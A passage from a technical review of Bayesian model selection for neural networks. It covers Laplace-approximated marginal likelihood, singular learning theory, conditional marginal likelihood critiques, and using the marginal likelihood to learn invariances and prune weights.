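For fixed architectures, the authors compared their method with cross-validation for setting the prior precision. A convolutional network reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their method and 77.4% with cross-validation. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 92.1% and 91.4%. For fully connected networks, the diagonal form of the method was worse than cross-validation, at 85.7% against 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The method matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian predictions on six of eight small regression datasets.

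The new method raised a residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 86.1%. This result is listed with the cross-validation comparisons, but the baseline took its hyperparameters from earlier published work. The gain also disappeared once the training set included randomly altered copies of the images, as was common practice. The baseline then reached 91.4% and the new method 91.2% to 91.3%, though the new method still assigned higher probabilities to the correct test labels.

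Immer and colleagues left batch normalisation out of these residual networks. This standard component rescales each unit's input to a fixed mean and variance, so multiplying all the weights into a unit by a constant leaves its output unchanged, and the data cannot determine the scale of those weights. A Gaussian prior always gives smaller weights higher density, so the peak of the posterior moves towards zero and the Laplace approximation has no proper peak to expand around. The networks instead used fixup, which makes deep residual networks trainable without normalisation.

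Removing batch normalisation doesn't entirely remove the problem of scale. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, proved that this rescaling nevertheless changes the Laplace estimate.

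The approximate marginal likelihood can differ between two networks that make identical predictions. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and two positive weights, a and c, and outputs acx for positive x. Suppose also that the squared inputs, divided by the noise variance, sum to 100. With a = c = 1, the prior precision that maximises the estimate is 0.50. With a = 10 and c = 0.1, it is 0.01, and the estimated log marginal likelihood is 3.9 nats lower, although the predictions are the same. The true marginal likelihood averages over all weights, so this difference comes from the approximation. A comparison of two architectures is partly arbitrary if it depends on how their training runs happened to divide scale between layers.

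Pal and Rai fix this by converting the network to a standard version, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have a set balance, before computing the estimate. Their theorems guarantee that every rescaled copy gets the same score, but this consistency does not necessarily make the score a better predictor of test accuracy.

### Tests since 2021

The study is small by the standards of 2026. Its largest network had 27.5 million weights, and its images were at most 32 pixels square. Lotfi and colleagues retested the ranking in 2022 and found that it could reverse when the prior precision was fixed instead of optimised. The marginal likelihood now seems to be used mainly to select hyperparameters. The paper *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for Laplace approximations, describes it as a common way of doing so.

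A newer test covers more architectures but uses smaller networks. Islam, Deighan and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting*, scored 136 convolutional networks for forecasting the blood glucose of a simulated diabetic patient. They trained the networks on seven days of data and tested them on one. The networks varied in depth and in how far back in time their filters reached, and those in the middle of the range scored highest. Two high-scoring networks forecast more accurately than a deeper, low-scoring one, but these three networks are weak evidence about the other 133.

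For later experiments, which included records from real patients, the authors sorted candidate networks into size classes and started with the smallest. They used the marginal likelihood to shortlist networks within each class, but accepted a network only if its forecasts met a fixed standard on held-out data. Some high-scoring networks failed, and the procedure then moved to the next size class. This is a more modest use of the score, because it reduces the validation work but doesn't determine the final choice.

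### One peak among many

Even an exact Hessian describes only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model with a single weight w. The data come from a Gaussian with mean sin(w) and variance 1, and the prior on w is uniform between −a and a. The sine repeats every 2π, so the posterior has identical peaks at regular intervals.

When a doubles, the prior density at each peak halves but the number of peaks doubles, so once the prior is wide enough, the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace estimate halves because it includes only one peak. Between a = 10 and a = 100, the estimate falls by a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, while the true value hardly changes. Using this estimate to set the width of the prior would therefore make the prior too narrow. In a neural network, a narrow prior can exclude distinct solutions that would improve predictions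 when averaged.

The evidence lower bound described earlier averages the loss over a region instead of relying on the curvature at one point, so it can cope better with an irregular peak. But finding the approximating distribution takes several epochs of optimisation, whereas a Laplace estimate can be computed for any network that has already been trained. The approximating distribution is usually a Gaussian with independent weights, which needs a mean and a variance for each weight and still covers only one peak.

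Sampling can in principle recover the whole integral. The simplest method draws weights from the prior and averages the resulting likelihoods, but almost no draw fits the data. If the region that fits has a prior probability of e^−15,000, finding it takes about e^15,000 draws. Annealed importance sampling instead moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, estimates the ratio of normalising constants between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies these ratios together. Variants of it give both upper and lower bounds on the integral.

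These samplers need a lot of computation at each step. To correct their errors, they typically need gradients over the entire training set, while ordinary training uses small batches. They also don't usually provide a gradient for adjusting the prior. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet successfully used sampling to estimate and optimise the marginal likelihood of models with millions of parameters.

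### Why counting weights misleads

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids the Hessian altogether. As the number of examples n grows, the curvature along a well-determined direction grows in proportion to n. The posterior's width then shrinks as 1/√n, which costs ½ log n nats. If all d weights are well determined, keeping only the terms that grow with n gives

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (d/2) log n,

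where ŵ is now the best-fitting set of weights.

The BIC penalty is far too large for modern networks. With 50,000 images, it is 5.4 nats per weight, so the penalty for a residual network with 268,000 weights would be 29 nats per image. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per image. BIC would therefore rank the network below a model that ignores the images.

The Laplace estimates of Immer and colleagues penalize extra weights far less than BIC does. Their score was 0.06 nats per image lower for a 110-layer residual network than for a 20-layer one with 1.45 million fewer weights, whereas BIC's penalty would have been 157 nats per image higher. Most of the added weights evidently had little curvature compared with their prior precision, so they added almost nothing to the Laplace penalty.

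BIC's derivation fails when the Hessian is degenerate, meaning that it has zero curvature in some directions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers this case by measuring volume instead of curvature. Consider all the weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume behaves like

constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. With n examples, the data can distinguish differences in expected loss of about 1/n, so the marginal likelihood's penalty is roughly minus the log of the volume at ε = 1/n. This gives

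λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

When every direction is curved, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which reduces the expression to BIC. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the same expression gives how much longer a suitable two-part code is than one based on the true distribution.

The smallest interesting case is a network with one linear hidden unit, which has an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂, so an input x produces the output w₁w₂x. If the correct output is always zero, the network doesn't need the unit, and its expected squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂². The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross rather than a single point.

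Suppose both weights have a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε when w₁w₂ < √ε. If w₁ is below √ε, any w₂ will do, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ must be below √ε/w₁, and integrating this from √ε to 1 gives √ε × ½ log(1/ε). The total is

√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while d/2 = 1.

With 10,000 examples, the area is 0.056, a penalty of 2.9 nats, while the BIC penalty is 9.2 nats. With a million examples, the penalties are 4.8 and 13.8 nats. The penalty for unneeded units is therefore much smaller than a count of their weights suggests, and BIC is biased against wide networks.

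The Laplace approximation has a different problem here, because its penalty depends on where along the cross training stopped. At (1, 0) the loss curves in one direction and is flat in the other, so the approximation correctly counts one constrained direction. At (0, 0) both curvatures are zero, so it counts none. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example (u + v)², which also has two weights and λ = 1/2. But the Hessian of that loss has one curved direction everywhere, so half the number of curved directions gives the correct λ.

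### Estimating λ in real networks

Nobody can work out λ by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate a local version around one trained solution. They draw weights near that solution from a distribution that favours low loss, average the increase in loss over the draws, and multiply by a number τ that sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues show that the result is half of MacKay's γ, the number of well-determined parameters. When the loss is not quadratic, the estimate can also include constraints that curvature misses. For example, a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum contributes 1/4 to λ, though the curvature there is zero.

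The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large τ keeps the draws close to the solution and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier. If τ is too small, the draws can wander into the region of another solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that sampling can also take many epochs to settle.

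Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a larger λ tended to be harder to compress. When the researchers compressed the models by storing weights less precisely, the relation was close to linear over much of training. They treat this as an independent check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

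Ji and colleagues later found reason for caution in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the trained solution. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions gave an estimate that reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues instead explicitly restricted the draws to a region where predictions stayed the same, and sampled one attention head or feedforward block at a time.

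These studies compare training checkpoints, compressibility and parts of a model, but they do not use λ to choose an architecture. Choosing one with λ would also require the constant that the λ log n formula leaves out. That constant can differ between architectures, and it need not be small when a network has billions of weights.

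## When the marginal likelihood ranked networks wrongly

The ranking of image classifiers by marginal likelihood reversed when Lotfi and colleagues stopped tuning the prior precision during training. They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following the set-up of Immer and colleagues. The convolutional networks had 2 to 32 channels in their first layer, and the residual networks had 8 to 101 layers. They gave every network the same fixed prior precision, then repeated the comparison with other values, including 100, 0.1 and 0.001.

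At a precision of 100 on CIFAR-100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on the test set. As the precision fell, the correlation became increasingly negative, so choosing by marginal likelihood would have tended to favor less accurate networks. The accuracies barely changed. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

The Laplace formula shows how a prior can change the score a lot while barely changing the predictions. In a direction where the data give the loss a curvature of 1,000, the penalty is 1.2 nats at a prior precision of 100 and 6.9 nats at 0.001, while the posterior width only rises from 0.030 to 0.032. If one network has 10,000 more such directions than another, lowering the precision reduces its score by 57,000 nats more than the other's, or 1.1 nats for each of the 50,000 training images, although both networks predict almost as before.

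Tuning the precision helped, but how much depended on the number of precisions. The marginal likelihood again correlated positively with accuracy when each layer had its own precision, as in the original study. With one precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive across all 25 networks but negative among the plain convolutional ones. Lotfi and colleagues object that no theory determines how many precisions to use, and that too many would also break the correlation. If every weight had its own prior mean and variance, the prior could concentrate on the trained weights, which would remove the penalty and leave only the training fit.

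They demonstrated this kind of overfitting with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose marginal likelihood has an exact formula. They used a small neural network as the mean of the distribution and chose the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood on 50 data points. The predictions were confident but wrong outside the range of those points.

### A poor estimate or the wrong quantity

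The reversal has two possible explanations. The Laplace estimate may be far from the true marginal likelihood, in which case a better approximation would help. Or the true marginal likelihood may itself rank trained networks badly, and designers would then need a different score.

There is good evidence against the Laplace estimate. The sin(w) example showed that it penalises wide priors too heavily. In a separate experiment with six well-known architectures, from LeNet with 62,000 weights to VGG19 with 20 million, Lotfi and colleagues found that the estimate fell steeply as the number of weights rose. Antorán, Allingham and colleagues (2022) identified pathologies in a linearised version of the estimate when they applied it to modern networks, and adapted the method to fix these problems. Pal and Rai later proved that rescaling a network's weights changes the estimate.

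Even if the estimates were bad, the marginal likelihood itself may also be a poor way to rank networks. The experiment with 25 networks cannot separate these two problems, because it has no exact marginal likelihoods to compare with the estimates. Smaller models allow that comparison because their marginal likelihoods can be computed exactly.

### Two models with exact answers

The simplest case is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean u. The prior on u is itself Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After N observations, the posterior mean is

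(sum of observations + μ/σ²) / (N + 1/σ²).

As the prior's width σ grows, the terms containing σ disappear and the predictions approach fixed values. But once the prior is wide, each further tenfold increase in σ divides the marginal likelihood by ten.

Suppose ten observations average exactly 1, the true mean. The table compares three wide priors centred on 0 with a narrow, misplaced prior used by Lotfi and colleagues, with mean 2 and variance 0.07. Scores are in nats, relative to the first row.

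| Prior on the mean | Log marginal likelihood | Posterior mean | Expected loss on a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, σ = 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Centred on 0, σ = 100 | −2.3 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Centred on 0, σ = 1,000 | −4.6 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Centred on 2, σ = 0.26 | +0.3 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The three wide priors give the same predictions but very different scores. The misplaced prior has the highest score and the worst predictions. No approximation is involved, so the ranking comes from the marginal likelihood itself.

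The other case is closer to choosing an architecture, because the models differ in size. A Fourier model of order D adds up waves:

f(x) = Σ (a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx)), for d = 1 to D.

Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 points from an order-9 function, with x between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. They compared an order-9 model, which has 18 coefficients, with an order-3 model, which has 6. Both priors gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1. Only the order-9 model could represent the true function, and it fitted it much better, but its log marginal likelihood was lower, at 28.9 nats against 53.8 for the order-3 model.

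The marginal likelihood factorises into the probability of each next point given the earlier ones. Averaged over 200 orderings of the data, the log of this probability was higher for the order-3 model until about 50 points had been seen, and higher for the order-9 model after that. The order-3 model's early advantage was larger per point, so the order-9 model's total log probability didn't catch up until 297 points. Between about 50 and 296 points, the marginal likelihood therefore selected the model that predicted worse.

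A defender of the marginal likelihood can reply that the order-9 model had a bad prior. The true coefficients of the dth wave came from a distribution with standard deviation 1/d², which is 1/81 for the ninth wave, but the model's prior had a standard deviation of 1. If the data determine a ninth-wave coefficient precisely, a prior 81 times too wide lowers the log marginal likelihood by about log 81 = 4.4 nats. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior that matched the true distribution, its marginal likelihood was the highest of the three. MacKay made the same argument about the robot arm.

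The correction made almost no difference for someone choosing a trained model, though, because the order-9 model's predictions were nearly identical under either prior after about 50 points. A designer comparing architectures also seldom knows the right prior for each. The exact cases show that the marginal likelihood can rank models wrongly even without the Laplace approximation, if the prior fits one model better than another. They don't show how much of the reversal among the 25 networks came from such differences in fit.

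### Leaving out the early predictions

Since the trouble lies in the early predictions, Lotfi and colleagues proposed leaving them out. The conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the data from item m onwards, given the items before it:

log p(d_m, …, d_n | d₁, …, d_(m−1)) = Σ log p(d_i | d₁, …, d_(i−1)), for i = m to n.

With m = 1, this is the ordinary log marginal likelihood. With m = n, only the last item counts, and averaging over all orderings gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each item from all the others. In the Gaussian example, almost all of the difference between the three wide priors comes from the first observation, so a score that starts at the second is almost the same for all three.

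In 1996 James Berger and Luis Pericchi used a similar quantity to compare models whose priors are too vague to give a usable marginal likelihood. Applying the idea to neural networks was new in 2022.

Dropping the early terms also makes the score easier to estimate. The conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later data averaged over the posterior from the earlier data. Networks drawn from that posterior fit fairly well, whereas almost no network drawn from the prior does. But the result depends on the order of the data. Averaging over several random orders reduces this dependence, and with a large dataset one order may be enough.

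For the Fourier models, the authors scored predictions made after the first 85 or so points and averaged the scores over 200 orderings of the data. They report 11.45 nats for the order-3 model and 28.9 for the order-9 model. The second figure looks like a misprint, because it is also the order-9 model's full marginal likelihood. With noise of 0.1, the probability density of a point cannot exceed 3.99, a log density of 1.38 nats, so 16 points can contribute at most 22 nats. Even predictions from the true function would average only 0.88 nats per point, or about 14 in total. The order-9 model's advantage was therefore probably two or three nats instead of 17. Its better predictions after 50 points still support the direction of the result.

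A Gaussian process with 50 data points gave a cleaner comparison. When the model assumed twice the true noise level, the marginal likelihood was highest at a setting that gave the worst test predictions. The conditional score, which conditions on the first 45 points, followed test performance much more closely. With the correct noise level, both scores predicted test performance adequately.

### Ranking the 25 networks again

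To apply the conditional score to the image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training images and fitted a Laplace approximation to the posterior. They then rescaled the posterior's width to give the best accuracy on another 5%. The score was the log probability of the remaining 15%, averaged over 20 networks drawn from the rescaled posterior. For CIFAR, these splits contained 40,000, 2,500 and 7,500 images. They compared the scores with the test accuracy of networks trained on all 50,000.

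The conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at every fixed precision. In the experiment with six architectures, on training sets of 250 to 45,000 images, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with the log probability of the test labels on small training sets but negatively on larger ones, while the conditional score correlated positively at every size. In theory, the marginal likelihood selects the right model given enough data, if that model is among the candidates, but 45,000 images were evidently far from enough for these networks.

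The largest convolutional networks were an exception. They were more accurate than their conditional scores suggested, because they were badly calibrated. A network is well calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. These networks were overconfident, and a log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.001 adds a penalty of 6.9 nats, as much as giving it 0.9 on 66 images.

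Temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, corrected the overconfidence. The correlation between the conditional score and accuracy then improved, especially for the large networks. So part of the misranking came from using a score that depends on the predicted probabilities to predict accuracy, which depends only on how many predictions are correct.

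They also replaced the Laplace approximation with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that it samples weights from the posterior. The conditional score again followed accuracy, with the same exception, so its good result is unlikely to be an artifact of the Laplace approximation. There is no comparable check on the bad result of the full marginal likelihood, because sampling could not estimate that likelihood for networks of this size.

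At a precision of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, validation loss did about as well as the conditional score when predictions were averaged over the posterior. The validation loss of single trained networks did worse: it ranked the convolutional networks in roughly the right order but not the residual ones, and overall, lower loss went with lower accuracy. Single networks tend to be more overconfident than posterior averages, which would explain the difference. A designer who cares about accuracy can avoid the problem by comparing held-out accuracies instead of losses.

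### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the marginal likelihood measures performance on unseen data, averaged in a particular way, although in the dispute so far the two have been treated as opposed.

Take n data points and hold out p of them. Let the model learn from the other n − p, and record the average log probability it gives to a held-out point. Averaging again over every possible choice of the p points gives a score S(p). The theorem is

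log p(D) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

The result follows from averaging the factorised form of the marginal likelihood over all orders of the data, since every order gives the same total. In a random order, the first n − p items are a random training set and the next item is drawn at random from the remaining p, so its average log probability is S(p).

For example, if the coin with an unknown bias lands heads in eight of ten tosses, encoding a held-out toss takes an average of 1 bit when all ten are held out, 0.94 bits when nine are, and 0.86 bits when only one is. The ten averages, for one through ten held-out tosses, add up to the 8.95 bits found earlier.

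This gives supporters of the marginal likelihood several arguments. Every term in it scores a prediction of data the model has not seen, so it is more than a measure of fit with a penalty attached. One integral covers all 2ⁿ − 1 possible test sets, far more than anyone could evaluate separately. Fong and Holmes also proved that, apart from a choice of scale, the log probability is the only scoring rule of its kind whose total does not depend on how the data are ordered or divided.

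Critics can object that the average gives S(n) and S(1) the same weight. S(n) uses no training data, so it measures only how well someone chose the prior. S(1) uses all but one of the points for training, which is close to the situation of a designer who will train on everything. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms come from models trained on, on average, less than 5% of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), a review that restates the theorem, calls it a bit odd to use validation sets as large as the whole dataset.

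The ranking of neural networks often changes with the size of the training set. In the experiment with six architectures, GoogLeNet did better than ResNet-18 on small training sets and worse on large ones. Averaging over training sizes does no harm if the ranking stays the same, but if it changes, the average can favour a network for how well it did with a few hundred images, even if the designer has 45,000.

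Fong and Holmes recommend dropping the early terms by training first on 10% or 50% of the data and then adding up the scores on the rest, which gives the conditional marginal likelihood averaged over orderings of the data. They tested this on 100 points scattered around a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1. The candidate models were a constant, a line and a quadratic. They widened the prior on the slope and the quadratic coefficient but not the prior on the constant. The preparatory scores below use 10% of the data for the initial training, and Fong and Holmes rescaled them to be comparable with the full scores.

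| Model | Full score, prior variance 1 | Full score, prior variance 10,000 | After preparation, variance 1 | After preparation, variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.8 | −158.8 (highest) | −153.8 | −153.8 |
| Line (true) | −156.3 (highest) | −160.8 | −150.8 (highest) | −150.9 (highest) |
| Quadratic | −157.8 | −166.9 | −151.9 | −152.3 |

Making the prior 100 times as broad lowered the log marginal likelihood by about 4.6 nats (log 100) for each coefficient with that prior. The line has one such coefficient and the quadratic has two, and these losses were enough to give the constant the highest marginal likelihood. Training on ten points first removed nearly all of the effect.

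### When the conditional score is wrong too

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argued that leaving out early predictions doesn't solve the underlying problem. The conditional score still averages over training sizes, though fewer of them, so it can select a model that does well at the start of that range and worse at the end.

Two properties of a model determine whether the marginal likelihood ranks it wrongly. Prior–data conflict means the prior matches the data poorly, which hurts early predictions but matters less as data accumulate. Misspecification means no setting of the weights gives the true distribution, which limits the predictions however much data there is. If the model with the better prior is also the more misspecified one, it predicts better at first and worse later. Kirsch demonstrated this failure on a simple binary regression task and warned that the early phase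 can still involve a lot of data.

A made-up example gives an idea of the size of the error. Model A has a good prior but is misspecified, and its loss is 0.30 nats per example at every training size. Model B has a poor prior but can come closer to the truth, and after i examples its loss is 0.25 + 30/i. B overtakes A at 600 examples. With 1,000 examples in all, the conditional score depends on where it starts:

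| Training sizes included | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 999 | 0.300 | 0.327 |
| 500 to 999 | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| 800 to 999 | 0.300 | 0.283 |
| All 1,000 (the designer's case) | 0.300 | 0.280 |

The score selects the wrong model if it starts after 10% of the data, one of the two main settings that Fong and Holmes suggest, and the right one if it starts after 50% or 80%. A late start can still select the wrong model, but the mistake then adds less to the loss. If B's loss were 0.25 + 48/i, the score from example 800 onwards would narrowly favour A, although B would be better by only 0.002 nats after all 1,000 examples. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to an early cut-off. A late cut-off leaves fewer predictions to score, which makes the result noisier, and it brings the method closer to ordinary validation.

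Even leave-one-out cross-validation can mislead when the sample is small. Suppose seven of ten tosses are heads. When each toss is predicted from the other nine, the model with unknown bias has an average log loss of 1.02 bits, compared with 1 bit for the fair coin. Cross-validation therefore narrowly favors the fair coin, as the marginal likelihood did, although the model with unknown bias predicts the next toss better if the true probability of heads is 0.7.

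Kirsch also distinguishes the joint probability of a set of held-out data from the probability of each item on its own. The conditional marginal likelihood uses the joint probability, so the model can learn from one held-out item before predicting the next, whereas test performance measures each item separately. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, the posterior consists of two equally likely networks. One gives the correct labels of two images probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability for each image is 0.5, and the product of these averages is 0.25. The joint probability is the average of the two networks' products, which is 0.09. If both networks had given 0.5 to each image, test performance would have been the same, but the joint probability would have been 0.25. The two ways of scoring come to agree as the number of examples grows without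 limit, but a given dataset may be too small for that.

A blog post for the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, continued the criticism and questioned whether the conditional score is applicable and effective in deep learning. The question is fair because the score for the 25 networks came from training on 80% of the images and using a log loss to score averaged predictions on another 15%, which is a form of held-out validation.

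Lotfi and colleagues don't regard the resemblance to cross-validation as a defect. They argue that the conditional score's gradient can tune thousands of hyperparameters at once, whereas trying out combinations by cross-validation would be impractical. They tested this in deep kernel learning, where a neural network supplies the input features of a Gaussian process and all the network's weights count as hyperparameters. On regression problems with 100 to 700 training examples, maximising the conditional score gave better predictions than maximising the marginal likelihood when data were scarce, and the gap closed as data increased. In a test that trained on one set of handwritten characters and classified another, the conditional score raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel, but with a linear kernel it reached 75.6%, compared with 76.0% for the marginal likelihood.

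Even there, the conditional score didn't fix every problem with the marginal likelihood. On data from a Gaussian process with a known length scale, which sets how quickly the function varies, maximising either score overestimated the length scale when there were few points. Maximising the conditional score can also overfit the data used to compute it, as can happen with any validation set used to make many choices. And its gradient doesn't help with a short list of architectures, because a designer has to train each candidate anyway and can then count its errors on the held-out images.

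## Learning symmetries and pruning weights with the marginal likelihood

The gradient of the marginal likelihood is useful for tuning settings that are continuous or number in the thousands, such as how far a network should ignore the rotation of an image, or how strongly training should shrink each weight. Such settings can limit the functions a network can represent, by requiring the same answer for an image and its rotated copy or by fixing some weights at zero. Removing such a constraint, like adding hidden units, never raises the lowest possible training loss, so minimising that loss gives no reason to impose a constraint, even a correct one. The marginal likelihood averages the fit over the whole prior, so it can rise when a constraint excludes mostly functions that fit badly.

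Comparing a network with and without a constraint may also avoid some of the problems priors caused in ranking whole architectures. Both versions can have the same weights and prior on them, so a poorly chosen prior is likely to affect their scores in similar ways.

### How many components?

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. Bayesian PCA models each data point as a sum of direction vectors, each multiplied by a hidden random coordinate, plus noise. It places a Gaussian prior on the vectors. Leaving out a vector is equivalent to constraining its entries to be zero.

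Suppose there are 100 points in a plane, with noise known to have variance 1 in every direction. The measured variance is 1.2 along one axis and 1.0 along the other. Adding one direction vector to a model that has none improves the best possible fit by

50 × (1.2 − 1 − log 1.2) = 0.9 nats.

This gain is never negative, so the fit alone is never a reason to leave out another vector. But if the prior gives each entry of the vector a variance of 1, adding the vector lowers the log marginal likelihood by 1.5 nats, because most vectors drawn from that prior predict far more spread than the data show. If the measured variance is 2.0 instead of 1.2, adding the vector improves the best fit by 15.3 nats and raises the log marginal likelihood by 11.6, so the vector is worth including.

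In the example with variance 1.2, tuning the prior shrinks the vector instead of removing it. The marginal likelihood is highest when the prior variance is about 0.04, and the log marginal likelihood is then 0.2 nats higher with the vector than without it.

### Which transformations should a network ignore?

In *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) used the marginal likelihood to learn which changes to an image should leave a network's output the same (invariances). Designers usually supply this knowledge by hand, through the architecture or by training on altered copies of the images.

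Six numbers describe the invariance by setting the ranges of horizontal shifts, vertical shifts, rotations, horizontal scaling, vertical scaling and shearing. For each copy of an image, the method draws six random values between −1 and 1, multiplies each by the corresponding range, and applies the combined transformation. For example, a rotation range of π/2 produces angles between −90° and 90°. All six ranges start at zero, so images are initially unchanged.

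The network processes several transformed copies of each image and averages its outputs:

f̂(x) = (1/S) Σ f(xₛ), for copies s = 1 to S.

It does the same at test time. Ordinary data augmentation instead averages the losses computed on each copy. Averaging the outputs gives one prediction and one likelihood term per image, so the six ranges become part of the model and the marginal likelihood depends on them.

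On a version of MNIST with randomly rotated digits, minimising the training loss left all six ranges at zero. The Laplace estimate also contains the determinant of the Hessian, and this term favours the right invariance. Consider two images, one a rotated copy of the other. With a full range of rotations, both averages cover the same set of copies, so any change in the weights affects both outputs equally. For a network with one output, and with noise variance and prior precision both equal to 1, the penalty for the two images is

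½ log(1 + a + b + ab(1 − cos² φ)),

where a and b are the squared lengths of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights, and φ is the angle between these gradients. If a and b are both 100, gradients at right angles give a penalty of 4.6 nats, while identical gradients give 2.7. The invariance saves about 2 nats because the data constrain one direction in weight space instead of two.

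Adjusting the ranges requires the derivative of the log determinant. For a range η, it is

∂ log det H / ∂η = Σ trace(H⁻¹ ∂Hₙ/∂η), summed over the training examples n.

Standard software would have to store the intermediate results for the entire training set, which can take terabytes. Immer and colleagues instead make two passes through the data, the first to compute H⁻¹ without storing the intermediate results and the second to add up the derivatives batch by batch. They alternate gradient steps on the six ranges with ordinary training of the weights. They use a Kronecker-factored Hessian because diagonal versions did worse at learning invariances, and one learned the wrong invariances.

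The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with four altered versions of each: rotated by up to 180°, rotated by up to 90°, shifted by up to 8 pixels, and scaled by a factor between a half and two. One baseline had no learned invariance. The other, Augerino, learns the same six ranges by adding a fixed reward for larger values to the training loss. Here are the test accuracies of a small residual network on CIFAR-10:

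| Images | No learned invariance | Augerino | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Rotated up to 180° | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Rotated up to 90° | 59.9% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| Shifted | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |

A larger network reached 92.0% on the original images, compared with 87.7% for Augerino and 85.2% without learned invariance. On images rotated by up to 180°, the small network needed a tenth of the training data to match the final accuracy of the network without learned invariance. On MNIST the gains were smaller, and Augerino did slightly better on the fully rotated digits.

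Most of the gain over the network without learned invariance comes from using transformations at all. On fully rotated CIFAR-10, Augerino added 21 percentage points and the marginal likelihood added another 4. Tuned regularisers do not explain the gain, because the baseline also set its prior precisions by marginal likelihood.

The cause of those last 4 points is harder to identify. Augerino used a fixed weight decay, while the new method also tuned a prior precision for each layer, and no experiment gave Augerino the tuned precisions. The advantage also shrank in a residual network half as wide, where the new method led Augerino by at most 2.1 points and trailed it by 0.3 points on shifted images. The accuracy tables omit networks trained with hand-chosen transformations, the usual alternative.

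A more basic weakness of Augerino is that its reward relies on larger numbers meaning more invariance, and it failed when the researchers replaced each range by its reciprocal. It also had difficulty learning a partial rotation range at any of three reward strengths. Learning with the marginal likelihood found the correct range whether it was written directly or as a reciprocal. But on some scaled images it learned shifts instead of scaling, possibly because the six independent ranges cannot represent equal scaling in both directions.

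The extra computation is large. For one residual network on CIFAR-10, an epoch of training took 0.16 seconds without transformed copies and 1.9 seconds with 11 copies per image. Each update of the ranges and precisions took another 34.5 seconds.

### Pruning weights

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to save memory and computation. It works best if training has already pushed the unneeded weights close to zero. In *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024) encouraged this by giving weights separate prior precisions and tuning them by marginal likelihood. MacKay had done the same for the inputs of his energy forecasts. Giving every weight its own precision can mean tuning millions of precisions, which raises the risk of overfitting.

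A single weight shows how tuning separates needed from unneeded weights. Suppose the data alone would put the weight at m, and the loss has curvature λ there. The marginal likelihood is then highest when the prior variance is

1/α = m² − 1/λ,

or zero if that number is negative. With λ = 100, the weight's standard error is 0.1. If m is 0.5, the best prior variance is 0.24, and the weight shrinks only to 0.48. If m is 0.05, the best prior variance is zero, which removes the weight. A single weight decay for the whole network cannot treat the two weights so differently.

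In a real network, Dhahri and colleagues alternate gradient steps on the precisions with training, so unneeded weights become small but not exactly zero. They then rank each weight θ by the score

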